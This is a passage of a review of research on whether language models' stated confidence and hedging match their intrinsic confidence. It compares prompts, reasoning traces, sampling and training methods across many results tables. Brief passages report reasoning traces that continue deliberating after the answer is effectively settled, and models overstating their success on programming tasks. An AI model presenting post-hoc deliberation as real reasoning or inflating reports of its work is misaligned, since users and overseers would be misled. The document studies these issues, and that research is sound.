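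| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 to 0.121 | 0.562 to 0.597 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.328 to 0.276 | 0.516 to 0.528 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.219 to 0.214 | 0.527 to 0.539 |

Calibration error fell by about 0.05 for two of the models, but their confidence scores remained only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On two other datasets, on academic subjects and logical reasoning, AUROC, which measures this separation, changed by between −0.016 and +0.020. The instruction therefore made the models somewhat less overconfident, but mostly didn't help them distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. These are small models, and the instruction is simpler than the prompts in *MetaFaith*, so a longer reflection prompt or a stronger model might do better.

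## Whether long reasoning makes reports more faithful

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. This text, called the trace, is full of phrases such as "wait" and "maybe", so the models seem to do without prompting what a reflection prompt asks for. Even so, the evidence so far suggests that their wording doesn't follow their intrinsic confidence more closely than an ordinary model's does, and that hesitation in the trace is a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. Long reasoning does often improve the confidence score that a model states at the end.

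### Measuring confidence in the middle of a trace

Researchers usually estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, but this works poorly for reasoning traces. Two runs on the same problem may take different routes, so a step in one may have no counterpart in the other. If a model uses algebra in one run and a diagram in the next, the switch doesn't mean it had low confidence in the algebra. Steps also have no clear boundaries, and each depends on the ones before it.

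*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* splits each reasoning trace into steps at blank lines and compares the decisiveness of each step with three estimates of the model's confidence at that point.

| Estimator | How it works |
|---|---|
| Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) | Averages the probabilities of the step's tokens, using the model's activations to select those most closely linked to the previous step, then blends in the confidence of earlier steps |
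| DeepConf | Measures how far the likeliest next token stands out from its rivals, averaged over the step |
| Sampling consistency | Restarts the model just before the step ten times and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step |

Each measure has its own distortions. RCC, for example, weights the current step at 0.4 and the running estimate at 0.6. If confidence has been steady at 0.9 and drops to 0.4 on one step, RCC falls only to 0.70, so a well-placed hedge on that step would look too cautious.

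DeepConf takes the negative logarithms of the five highest token probabilities, averages them, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. A model that gives one token 96% and four others 1% each gets only 0.46, while one evenly split between five tokens gets 0.20, the lowest possible score. The researchers chose the 8 to suit the range of values in their early experiments. Dividing by 6 instead would raise every uncapped score by a third, so the size of the gap between DeepConf and decisiveness means little, and how the two rise and fall together is more informative.

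Sampling consistency comes closest to the usual definition of intrinsic confidence, but an estimate from only ten continuations is even noisier than *MetaFaith*'s estimate from 20 answers.

### Moderate scores and weak correlations

The study gives full results for only two of its seven models. These are DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small Qwen model trained on the reasoning traces of a much larger model, and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Both answered five sets of 756 to 1,000 questions each, covering olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science, law, expert knowledge and the interpretation of short stories. The table shows averages over the five sets when the models were not asked to express confidence.

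| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Confidence (RCC, DeepConf, sampling) | 0.73, 0.77, 0.68 | 0.81, 0.69, 0.76 |
| cMFG* (RCC, DeepConf, sampling) | 0.77, 0.78, 0.66 | 0.73, 0.76, 0.67 |

The average gap between how sure a step sounds and how sure the model seems to be was 0.22 to 0.34, which the researchers call moderate faithfulness. The correlations are easier to interpret, because cMFG*, which averages faithfulness over the range of confidence a model shows, has no fixed baseline. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency. For single steps, the correlations were 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling consistency.

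The higher correlation may partly reflect style. A line of routine algebra sounds decisive and its tokens are predictable, whether or not the model has chosen the right approach.

Sampling from the middle of a trace has the opposite problem, as one of the paper's examples shows. In a story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard without Charles seeing, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly chose the dashboard. Its sampling confidence was 1.0 because the model took the same steps each time it restarted. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps and answered correctly with a confidence of 0.54. The estimator measures whether the model would continue the same way from a given point, and a long search has more places to diverge even if it always ends at the same answer.

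### Hesitant wording without matching doubt

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two ordinary models with versions trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change on graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in tokens | 800 to 7,300 | 800 to 8,100 |
| Decisiveness | 0.80 to 0.46 | 0.96 to 0.58 |
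| RCC confidence | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| DeepConf confidence | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.91 to 0.82 |
| cMFG* with RCC | 0.82 to 0.53 | 0.88 to 0.64 |

Llama sounded far more hesitant after training, although both estimates of its confidence rose. Qwen's DeepConf score fell, but by much less than its decisiveness did. The researchers conclude that reasoning training makes models sound more cautious without making that caution faithful.

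Two features of the scoring probably exaggerate this. First, the judge's instructions give a decisiveness of 0.011 to an example made up of just two questions (one is "Are you open to changing your view?"). A trace with many questions like "Is that angle right?" will therefore score as extremely unsure, even if the model is only checking its work. Second, both confidence estimates in this comparison depend on token probabilities. A model trained on traces full of "wait, let me check" will predict those words with high probability, whether or not it is confident in the answer. The paper gives no sampling estimates for these models.

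The effect also depends on the kind of training. DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B share a base model, but DeepSeek-R1-8B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces (distillation), while Qwen3-8B went through Qwen's own reasoning training. On expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B had a cMFG* of 0.79 with DeepConf, against 0.55 for Qwen3-8B, whose wording was much less decisive than its token probabilities. The distilled model also differed from DeepSeek-R1, which was less decisive and less confident despite being more accurate.

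*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expressed doubt predicts errors, using GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 small open models. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models. On text questions, responses that expressed doubt were 14 percentage points less likely to be correct.

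That could mean that models hesitate over hard questions, so the researchers also sampled eight traces for each question and compared those that expressed doubt with those that didn't. Ordinary models were still 9 points less accurate when they expressed doubt, but for reasoning models the difference disappeared. Reasoning models' hesitation may show that a question is hard, but it didn't show which attempts had gone wrong. GPT-4o saw the correct answers while labelling, which could have biased the labels, but this would be more likely to create a link between doubt and error than to hide one.

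A model may write out some of its deliberation after it has effectively settled on an answer, and readers can't tell from the text when this has happened. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace in which a probe predicted the model's choice with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model still went on to compare the options. In another trace, on a programming question, the probe's confidence rose only as the model worked through the choices.

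### Reflection prompts on reasoning models

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression* also tested the strongest *MetaFaith* prompt together with a request to express confidence in the trace. The *MetaFaith* prompt describes the model as sensing its own confidence and lists hedges with probabilities. These averages over the five datasets compare results with no such prompt and with both instructions.

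| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% to 55% | 58% to 59% |
| Decisiveness | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.62 |
| cMFG* with RCC | 0.771 to 0.766 | 0.734 to 0.739 |
| cMFG* with DeepConf | 0.784 to 0.783 | 0.759 to 0.759 |
| cMFG* with sampling | 0.660 to 0.654 | 0.674 to 0.679 |

Prompting reasoning models to reflect on their confidence changed no faithfulness score by more than 0.006. This fits the suspicion that such prompts help ordinary models mostly by making them hedge more, since reasoning traces already contain many hedges and the prompt hardly changed how decisive they sounded.

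However, the researchers scored the trace, not the final answer. The *MetaFaith* prompt asks for hedges in "every answer you give", so it may have changed the answers in ways the scores couldn't reflect. Many hosted services hide the trace or show only a summary, so the wording of the answer matters more to their users.

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the smaller model, which rose from 63% to 77% on olympiad mathematics. Many of its traces on those problems ended close to the limit of about 20,000 tokens, so some of the gain could come from shorter reasoning that reached an answer before the limit, rather than from better self-assessment.

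### Confidence scores stated after reasoning

Long reasoning looks more useful when researchers test the final confidence score against the facts. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. Each model answered a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows the change from the ordinary model to a reasoning model on trivia questions.

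| Ordinary and reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 72% to 73% | 0.129 to 0.042 | 0.769 to 0.782 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 81% to 82% | 0.084 to 0.029 | 0.675 to 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 72% to 69% | 0.130 to 0.104 | 0.749 to 0.763 |

The paper reports that reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Accuracy barely changed, so better answers can't explain the better calibration scores. The count of 33 is slightly too high, because the paper's full tables contain a fourth exception. The results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical to three decimals on every dataset, which suggests a copying error.

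The benefit also depended on how the models reported their confidence. When they gave a number instead of choosing a level, the reasoning model had a higher calibration error than its ordinary counterpart in three of eight comparisons. Its AUROC was still higher in all eight, by 0.09 on average. The more dependable gain is therefore in separating right from wrong answers, which ordinary prompts rarely improve.

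Very little of this gain came from reflection on confidence. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence even when prompted to, so the researchers inserted a sentence into the trace to make them start. They then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked for its confidence again.

| Trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
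| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The hedges seem to have lowered its confidence overall without helping it identify its errors. Removing the alternative answers harmed calibration most, perhaps because it left the model with a one-sided case for its answer. Considering other answers to the question helped the model most, and this is different from considering how sure it was.

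Users can prompt an ordinary model to use exploratory reasoning. Yoon and colleagues gave three models three examples of it and reported improvements on every measure, but their baseline was a two-message request that had made the models worse. Compared with the original single-message request, AUROC on trivia rose from 0.675 to 0.796 for GLM-4 and from 0.749 to 0.798 for EXAONE, but only from 0.769 to 0.784 for Qwen2.5. On a second set of factual questions, Qwen2.5's AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.696.

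Making a model reason longer by adding "Wait" to the end of its trace brought no consistent improvement. Reasoning training may have a drawback that these scores don't measure. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that it improved stated confidence on reasoning tasks but made models say "I don't know" significantly less often on factual ones.

### Why reasoning can raise confidence in wrong answers

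Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Yoon's conclusion in *Multiple Choice Questions*. They had seven ordinary models answer the MMLU questions twice, once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step, and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen letter. Reasoning raised that probability for every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

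Accuracy also rose, which can hide worse calibration, so the researchers looked separately at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. On those questions, reasoning increased calibration error for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

This is probably because the model reads its own reasoning before it writes the letter. Once the reasoning favors option B, "B" is the obvious continuation. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) supports this for models that read images, finding that an answer's probability was higher the more often the reasoning had already mentioned it. This may not be the whole explanation. In one of Fu's examples, a model wrongly listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom of anaphylaxis in its reasoning, then correctly chose it as the option that is not a symptom. The probability of that answer was still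 about 10 percentage points higher than without the reasoning.

The three main studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they test different things.

| Study | What it tests | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression* | The wording of each step | The model's estimated confidence at that step |
| Yoon and colleagues | The confidence level stated at the end | Whether the answer is right |
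| Fu and colleagues | The probability of the chosen letter | Whether the answer is right |

A single model could produce all three results. Suppose it reaches the correct answer, A, in 12 of 20 runs and B in the other 8. In every run, its reasoning is hesitant throughout, it gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99, and it states 60% confidence. The stated score is well calibrated over the 20 runs, but the letter's probability is far too high, and the hesitation is the same whichever answer the model reaches. The 60% score is faithful for A but too high for B, which the model reaches in only 40% of the runs. Tests against accuracy can't detect that kind of error, and Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how often the models would repeat their answers.

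Longer reasoning can also make stated scores more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. Because all the answers were wrong, any rise in confidence counted as an error. The comparison leaves out correct answers, for which higher confidence would have been appropriate. On tasks with many valid solutions, however, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more cautious.

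### Tests on newer models

Tests published in the second half of 2026 show no steady benefit from more reasoning. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 private multiple-choice questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested confidence in proofs for 398 problems in theoretical computer science. At GPT-5.6 Sol's three highest effort settings, from lowest to highest, an automated verifier accepted 12%, 16% and 18% of its proofs, while its calibration error was 11.7%, 4.3% and 10.8%.

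*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving a problem. On logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. On trivia, the scores before and after differed much less. The two kinds of confidence aren't quite comparable, however. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards is about one particular answer.

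Differences between developers' models can be larger than the effect of reasoning effort. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers in one condition at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence, got 89% of its answers right, and used a wider range of confidence scores. *AgentTime* (2026) had models estimate their own scores on programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated over 90% for work that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 percentage points.

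These tests all compare stated confidence with results. They don't measure how consistently the models answer, so Fable 5's better calibration could come from reporting its uncertainty more faithfully or from having more accurate intrinsic confidence.

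## What repeated sampling and training achieve instead

Reflection prompts improve faithfulness less than repeated sampling or the best training methods do. Repeated sampling works with any model but takes several calls per answer. Training adds almost no computation to each answer, but only someone who controls the model's weights can do it.

### Asking the question again

Consistency sampling needs only the model's text, but asking a question 10 or 20 times takes about that many times as much computation as asking it once. Comparing the replies takes further computation. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to compare 20 replies per question and rate the wording, which cost about 2.5 cents per question. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) used a small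 model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, which took less than 1% of the total computation.

Researchers usually define intrinsic confidence as agreement among repeated answers, so a report of that agreement is faithful apart from sampling error. The table gives the expected average faithfulness if a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a researcher checks each report against 20 new answers. These figures are approximate calculations from the definition, not experimental results.

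| Repeated answers used for the report | Expected faithfulness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

With one repeat, the reported confidence can only be 100% or 0%, but it still scores 0.67, which matches Llama 3.1 8B's average with a reflection prompt. Reporting 67% when the two answers agree and 33% when they don't would score about 0.79, because moderate figures can't be as far off as 100% or 0%. Mistakes in comparing the answers would make real scores somewhat lower.

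### Rating rival answers

Agreement among sampled answers can mislead, because a model may repeat the same error every time. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), also checks whether the model would accept rival answers. They suspect that a model that has little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. For example, it might give 60% confidence to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

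DINCO has the model generate several rival answers and rate each one in a separate call. It then divides the confidence in the original answer, c₀, by the total confidence:

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the confidence in rival *i*, and the weight wᵢ prevents double counting. If "1990" and "the year 1990" both appear among the rivals, each counts about half. A rival that doesn't contradict the original answer, such as "around 1980", counts for little. The maximum in the formula stops the method from raising confidence when the total is below 1.

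Suppose the model gives 60% confidence to 1980, 60% to 1990, 50% to 1985 and 30% to 1975. The total is 2.0, so the normalised confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30. DINCO averages this with the agreement among sampled answers. If two of five sampled answers are 1980, agreement is 0.40 and the final score is 0.35.

The separate calls matter because a model that sees all the rivals together can simply make its figures add up to 100%, which hides the kind of inconsistency Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions.

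The table compares methods on factual calibration. Agreement used ten samples, while DINCO used five samples and five rivals.

| Method | Qwen3-8B on trivia, ECE and AUROC | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, ECE and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), read from token probabilities | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.547, 0.644 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.220, 0.750 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.097, 0.879 | 0.089, 0.786 |
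| DINCO with text only | not reported | 0.161, 0.605 |

DINCO beats simple agreement among sampled answers on every measure here when it can use token probabilities. With text alone, it still improves calibration but is much worse at separating GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones (0.605 against 0.750). The same trade-off appears with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the loss in separation is smaller. Agreement is therefore the better guide for a user who sees only text and wants to know which answers to check.

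Wang and Stengel-Eskin also raised the number of ordinary samples to 100 for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions. Calibration hardly improved, and DINCO still did better with ten calls, which took 32% more computation than ten ordinary samples. Extra samples measure more precisely how consistent the model's answers are, but they can't correct the problem when those answers are too consistent.

DINCO's correction can also make a report less faithful. If a model gives the same answer in all five samples but would accept one rival answer just as readily, the two halves of the score are 1.0 and 0.5, and DINCO reports their average, 0.75. This may be closer than 1.0 to the answer's actual chance of being correct, but it is further from the model's intrinsic confidence.

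### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Training can limit repeated sampling to a single preparation stage, so it isn't needed for every answer. In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), Eikema and colleagues add hedges to a model's own answers to match how often it gives each one, then train the model on the hedged answers.

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. The researchers split each answer into assertions. They skipped this step in their experiments, because at least 98% of the answers made only one.
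3. A small model works out what share of the other nine answers don't contradict the assertion.
4. A table converts that share into a hedge. For example, 0.55 to 0.70 becomes "likely" and 0.80 to 0.90 becomes "very likely".
5. A second language model works the hedge into the sentence. A cheaper version just adds "It is likely" after the answer.

The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers. They don't need to know which answers are correct.

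Suppose seven of the ten answers give 1601 as the year Tycho Brahe died. Each agrees with six of the other nine, a share of 0.67, so the training text becomes "It is likely that he died in 1601". If one answer gives 1600 and the other nine contradict it, its training text becomes "It is impossible that he died in 1600".

The second sentence is odd, because a model that rarely gives a date has no grounds for calling the date impossible. Such wording was common after training. On PopQA, OLMo2 13B used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers. "I don't know" would have been more useful to readers, but answers calling something impossible can still get high faithfulness scores.

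Preparing the training data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning each model took about 2.5 hours on one high-end GPU. After that, the model needs only one call per answer. OLMo2 13B's cMFG score on PopQA rose from 0.58 with a plain request to 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions that weren't used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

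These scores are slightly above the 0.75 that uniform hedging could achieve. They may be inflated, because the judge and the training data used the same scale for hedges. The gain was smaller for Tülu3 8B, which went from 0.59 to 0.71.

### Rewarding faithful scores

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate finished examples. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes the better ones more likely. Liu and colleagues use a version called reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which also rewards the model for judging how faithful its scores are.

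1. The model first learns to write a confidence score after each sentence. It trains on 1,800 of its own answers, with scores calculated from 20 more answers to each question.
2. It then writes 32 scored answers to each of 2,000 PopQA questions, and a judge measures how well each sentence agrees with the model's other answers.
3. Each answer earns a reward, mainly for faithfulness. For a single sentence, this part is 1 − (stated confidence − measured confidence)². Smaller rewards cover accuracy, factual calibration and format.
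4. A separate prompt asks the model how well its scores match its confidence. The researchers compare this prediction with the actual share of sentences whose scores were within 0.10 of measured confidence.
5. If an answer is more faithful than average for its question, they multiply the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted − actual)².

Suppose an answer has one sentence with a stated confidence of 0.65 and a measured confidence of 0.70. The gap is below 0.10, so the answer's actual faithfulness counts as 1. If the model predicted a faithfulness of 0.9, Z is 0.99 and the training signal almost doubles. If it predicted 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the signal grows by only 36%. The training therefore reinforces faithful answers most strongly when the model also predicted that they would be faithful.

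An optional last stage has another language model turn the scores into hedges. The table gives average cMFG* scores and accuracy on ten datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, cMFG* | Qwen3-8B, cMFG* | Accuracy, Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.54 | 31%, 55% |
| Reflection prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 | 28%, 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 | 31%, 38% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 | 40%, 59% |
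| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.83 | 41%, 57% |
| RLMF with scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 | 41%, 57% |

The reflection prompt gained 0.07 for Llama, while RLMF gained 0.24. For Qwen, the gains were 0.09 and 0.29, or 0.03 and about 0.25 without ARC-Challenge, the science dataset with the implausibly low untrained score. RLMF's lead of 0.17 to 0.20 over the prompt doesn't depend on the untrained scores, which are uncertain.

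Training doesn't always beat prompting. FUT did about as well on Llama as the reflection prompt, and it cut Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 38%. Standard reinforcement learning, which leaves out the feedback on self-assessment, made Qwen less faithful than it was before training.

Llama's score of 0.84 also needs some qualification. Liu and colleagues describe the model as trained on a single dataset, but the first stage used examples from all ten test tasks. Those examples included measured confidence scores, so they taught the model more than a format. That stage alone raised its score to 0.72. Changing the tolerance in step 4 from 0.10 to 0.05 reduced the final score to 0.74. The published score comes from the best of many variants that the researchers compared on the same ten datasets.

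RLMF takes much more compute to set up than FUT. Each training run used six GPUs, and every question needed 32 answers plus calls to a judge. After training, the model gives a score in one call, or two if another model turns the score into hedges.

### Training scores to match the facts

Other researchers train models to state how likely an answer is to be correct, which improves factual calibration rather than faithfulness. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a stated confidence *p* a reward of 2p − p² when the answer is right and −p² when it is wrong.

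On average, this reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *p* equals its true chance *q* of being right, because the expected reward is 2pq − p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives about 0.24.

Training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 35% to 36%. The trained model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.166. A model that stated 36% for every answer could also get a very low calibration error, but its Brier score would be 0.23, so the trained model's confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right.

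This method needs questions with known answers, whereas FUT needs only the model's own samples. This method can also reduce faithfulness by teaching a model to state low confidence in a wrong answer it always gives.

### Steering the wording directly

Changing a model's activations as it runs can make its wording less certain without retraining it. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a single direction in several open models' activations that controls how uncertain their answers sound. When a model's answers varied more than its wording suggested, the researchers pushed its activations along that direction.

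For Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation between how uncertain the wording was and how much the answers varied rose from 0.34 to 0.55. Confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% of replies, but refusals rose from 19% to 28%. The researchers measured the variation by sampling. Trained probes could be used instead, but the results were somewhat worse.

The experiment shows that a model's wording is easy to adjust once someone has measured its uncertainty. The researchers supplied that measurement, so the experiment leaves open whether the model can make the same adjustment itself.

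### Whether training reveals or creates the ability

After RLMF, a model writes its confidence scores in one run, without seeing any other answers to the question. If those scores follow its intrinsic confidence, that run must contain something that predicts how often the model would give the same answer if asked again.

Results at different levels of confidence suggest that Llama's scores do depend on its confidence. After the first stage and standard reinforcement learning, its average faithfulness on PopQA was 0.71 for its least consistent answers, with confidence of at most 0.1, and 0.90 for its most consistent, with confidence above 0.9. If its scores were uniform or random, regardless of confidence, these two figures could add up to no more than 1.2, because the two groups are at least 0.8 apart on the confidence scale and a score closer to one is further from the other. They add up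 to 1.61, and the equivalent total on MMLU was 1.57.

FUT gives some evidence that trained models can hedge reasonably well before they state an answer, as in "It is likely that Woody Allen was the director". On PopQA, the version with hedges worked into the sentence scored 0.71 to 0.79 across three models, while the version with hedges at the end scored 0.59 to 0.73. But a hedge that comes first may also influence the answer. This training may lead a model that has written "It is almost impossible that" to continue with a name it would rarely give.

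Eikema and colleagues describe their training as bringing out uncertainty that the model already contains. This is true in that the untrained model's answers already vary, but training may create the ability to report that variation in a single run. Before training, the words the model uses to describe its confidence might have had no connection to how much its answers vary. Thousands of examples with measured confidence could build that connection, or teach the model which kinds of questions deserve low scores.

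Transfer to new tasks helps distinguish these possibilities. A model that had learned only which PopQA questions are hard should do badly on mathematics. Liu and colleagues repeated RLMF with four different training datasets, covering obscure facts, unanswerable questions, hallucination detection and mathematics. Average scores for both models stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with every dataset. However, the models had already seen examples from every test task during the first stage, which weakens this evidence.

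The runs that skipped that stage are a better test. Llama transferred well. Trained only on PopQA's questions about people, films and books, it scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on eight other datasets, including 0.82 on competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B averaged only about 0.69 over the ten datasets, slightly above its 0.67 with FUT.

Llama therefore seems to have learned something more general than facts about its training questions. However, it may have learned a general sense of difficulty rather than gained access to its own uncertainty. Researchers could test this by training a second model to predict the first model's agreement from the same questions and answers. If the second model did just as well, the first model's performance could be explained without private information. Ashuach and colleagues ran a similar test for correctness and found that a model's own activations gave only a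 small advantage.

Guo and colleagues found that training a model to state a final score left most of its internal representations nearly unchanged and mainly altered how late layers turned them into a number. They conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already there. When they instead trained the model to insert a marker at doubtful points in its reasoning, the late layers changed much more. But training that added a simple new way of combining existing information would also be expected to cause only a small internal change, so the experiment makes their explanation more plausible without ruling this one out.

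A better prompt might bring out the ability if it already exists. But if training creates the ability, a prompt that describes the model as highly self-aware can't replace the thousands of measured examples.

### When a prompt is still the sensible choice

The methods differ most in the access and preparation they require.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
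| Reflection prompt | Text | None | 1 |
| Consistency sampling | Text | None | 10 to 20 |
| DINCO | Text, preferably with token probabilities | None | About 10 |
| FUT | Weights | About 18 hours | 1 |
| RLMF | Weights | Reinforcement learning on six GPUs | 1, or 2 with rewriting |
| Steering | Activations | Finding the direction and training probes | 1 |

Someone who runs an open model for many users can spread the cost of training over all of those users' questions. Most users of a hosted model have to choose between a prompt and repeated calls.

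For a short factual question where a mistake would have serious consequences, asking the model several times is the better choice. Asking just once more in a new conversation can help, because two contradictory answers are a clear warning. Two matching answers are weaker evidence, since the model may be repeating an error.

Prompting a model to reflect on its confidence makes more sense when repeating the request is impractical. A live chat service may have time for only one call. A long reply may contain dozens of claims, and other versions will include different ones, so comparing the versions takes considerable work. Repeating a request can also be unsafe if the model sends messages or changes files as it answers.

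A prompt is also reasonable when the reader needs only a rough warning, such as which parts of a draft to check. Before relying on it, a developer can sample several answers to each of a few dozen typical questions and see whether the prompt makes the model hedge more when its answers vary.
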